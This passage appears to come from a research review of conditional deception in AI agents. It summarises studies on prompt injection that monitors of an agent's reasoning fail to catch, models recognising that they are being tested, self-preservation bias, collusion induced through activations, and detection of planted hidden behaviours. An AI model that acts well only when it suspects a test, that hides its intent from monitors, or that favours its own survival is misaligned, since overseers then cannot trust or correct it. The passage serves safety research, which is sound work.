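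Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, ran this kind of test. Their agents read documents that contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted by a third party in the hope that the agent will follow it. The researchers stopped each agent at the point where it had just read the instruction, then restarted it several times from that identical state. If p(s) is the probability that an agent in state s follows the instruction, and ȳ is the average of p(s) over all states, the variance in outcomes splits into two parts:

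ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]

The first part comes from differences between states, and the second from what happens after the restart. In the two-situation example, the total variance is 0.25 and the first part is 0.16, so the starting situation accounts for 64% of it.

For Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, the starting state accounted for 91% of the variance in the outcome. When the model reasoned in writing first, the starting state accounted for 62%, and the rest depended on what the model went on to write. Any history stored in its activations at the start of that reasoning could therefore account for at most 62%.

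The outcome became more settled as the agent reasoned. In banking tasks, the share already determined rose from 66% at the start to 78% after 30% of the reasoning and 87% after 70%. Probes on the activations gave no earlier warning than the text did. During the first fifth of the reasoning, their scores for distinguishing runs from the same state ranged from 0.07 below to 0.03 above those of a word-based classifier.

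But the agent's reasoning did not always show what it would do. In one run, the planted instruction was to change an account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the instruction, and all six monitors that read its reasoning gave it a score near zero. The agent then changed the password. Jia and colleagues restarted four copies from the halfway point, and all four changed it too. Something the agent had read earlier was determining its action without appearing in its reasoning.

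The method would suit the study of conditional deception well, although following a planted instruction isn't deception. Researchers could restart the accounts agent many times from two states that differ only in whether an audit announcement appeared fifty steps earlier. If the agent overpays more often from one state than the other, the announcement caused the difference, and the repeated runs show how much of the variation is chance.

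### Recognizing a test

Few tasks require an agent to know that it is being tested. A math problem, for example, has the same answer whether it comes from a student or from a researcher testing the model. But an agent that behaved well only during tests would pass every test. Recognizing a test is the closest thing to a naturally occurring condition for deception that researchers have studied on a large scale. This doesn't always involve excess history, because the evidence of a test is often in the current prompt.

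*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. If a newer model misbehaves less in tests than an older one but also says more often that it is being tested, it may be better behaved in general, or it may have behaved better because it suspected a test.

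A model's answers are an unreliable measure of what it represents. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and used the difference in activations as a probe. In all six open models they examined, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model recognized a test, and the probe's score for a prompt only weakly predicted whether the answer would give such a sign, with correlations no higher than 0.19.

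Benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in style as well as purpose, so an AUROC of 0.7 could partly reflect style. However, pushing the activations along the probe's direction made models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Heidari and colleagues also found that two models trained only to predict text represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. The representation became clearer with the first stage of training on example answers, then stayed about the same. Since a model can learn this difference before being trained as an assistant, the representation is poor evidence of a plan to deceive.

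*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports that pushing GPT-OSS-20b's activations toward features associated with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, increased the model's recognition of tests. Pushing them toward features associated with scheming increased it about as much.

### What happens when researchers suppress the recognition?

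The most detailed attempt to separate recognition of a test from its effect on conduct is by Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when a model wrote that it was being tested. Each neuron j contributes its activity aⱼ times a fixed vector wⱼ to the residual stream. The researchers fixed every selected neuron at its average activity mⱼ from other parts of the reasoning, which changed the layer's output by

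Δ = Σⱼ (mⱼ − aⱼ) wⱼ

The models mentioned being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of their answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. On its face, this suggests that it had been refusing partly because it recognized a test.

But refusals also fell on questions where the model had never mentioned a test in the first place. With 30,000 neurons fixed, they dropped from 56.5% to 46.4% on those questions, compared with 54.5% when the researchers fixed the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons might therefore have been supporting refusal directly. To find out, Feng and colleagues took r, the direction of length 1 in the activations that is associated with refusal, and removed the part of the change that lay along it:

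Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

This brought back about half of the lost refusals, though the model still mentioned testing just as rarely. So about half of the apparent effect of test recognition came from neurons that also promote refusal. The lack of statements about testing explained another 4% to 10% of the effect. At most 39% to 47% could come from recognition that the model did not put into words, and other internal changes may account for some of that.

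Experiments on other models don't show a consistent effect either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) pushed a model's activations toward "evaluation" or "deployment", then tried to get it to comply with 200 harmful requests. Pushing toward "evaluation" raised the attacks' success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing toward "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model behaved better when it recognized a test.

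*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favored their own survival. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering the activations to suppress test recognition lowered the rate from 33.2% to 22.4%. If the model had been hiding this tendency from its testers, the rate should have risen. Steering in the opposite direction also lowered the rate, to 27.0%. Because both directions lowered it, the disturbance to the activations is a likelier cause than a change in what the model recognized. This model's results also varied a lot.

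These experiments show that researchers can change a model's representation of being tested, and that its behavior sometimes changes as a result. They don't show that models behave well in order to pass the test. An intervention strong enough to change this representation tends to change other things too, as the overlap with refusal shows. A cleaner test would vary the evidence instead, by giving a model two histories with the same current request and relevant facts, only one of which contained an earlier sign of testing.

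### How much the agent stores, or what it stores

No study here measured the total excess history of many agents and compared it with how often they deceived anyone. The total would probably not predict deception well, because even a very small memory can be dangerous.

Suppose the audit announcement appears in one episode in 1,000. An agent that always remembers whether it appeared stores, on average,

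h(0.001) = −0.001 · log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 · log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

When the coin's unknown bias is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, an honest agent that remembers the order of ten flips, and not just the number of heads, stores 4.99 bits it doesn't need. This is more than 400 times as much as the condition adds. A rarer condition adds even less to the total and is less likely to come up in ordinary testing.

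A total of zero would rule out waiting for a past event that is irrelevant to the task, but transformers practically never reach zero.

An experiment on collusion supports looking at content instead, because what an agent had read mattered more than how far its activations had moved. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) recorded how reading a document changed a language-model agent's activations, then removed the document and added only that change back. At one middle layer, this reproduced about half of the document's effect on the agent's willingness to go along with collusion. Random changes of the same size had significantly less effect (p = 0.004). The change from a neutral document also had less effect, though the evidence for this was weaker (p ≈ 0.05).

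The effect also depended on the layer. Changes that the study associated with emotions raised the probability of going along by 21 to 28 percentage points in two of the middle layers, but by less than 6 points from layer 30 onward. Two agents could therefore hold the same amount of the same information and act on it very differently.

If content is what matters, the difficulty is knowing which content to look for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing the condition. They take a trusted model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then give both models new prompts x and add up the differences between their activations h over all layers l:

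score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(trusted) − hₗ(suspect)‖

The trusted model has learned to imitate ordinary behavior but not the hidden behavior, so the score should jump near the condition that triggers the hidden behavior. It did so in tests on models with planted behaviors. One version of the score compares only the directions of the activations. On that version, prompts that met one model's condition scored an average of 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. For another model, the average was only 7 for prompts that met the condition and 3.7 for prompts that nearly met it.

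This comes closest to predicting hidden behavior from an amount, but the amount is measured for each prompt rather than for the agent, and it reflects unusual processing of any kind, not memory specifically. Haselhorst and colleagues also deliberately included test prompts close to the hidden conditions, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is reasonable when the condition depends on the topic of a question. But if an agent's condition is a particular event fifty steps earlier, the agent would give a high score only if the test histories included that event or something like it.
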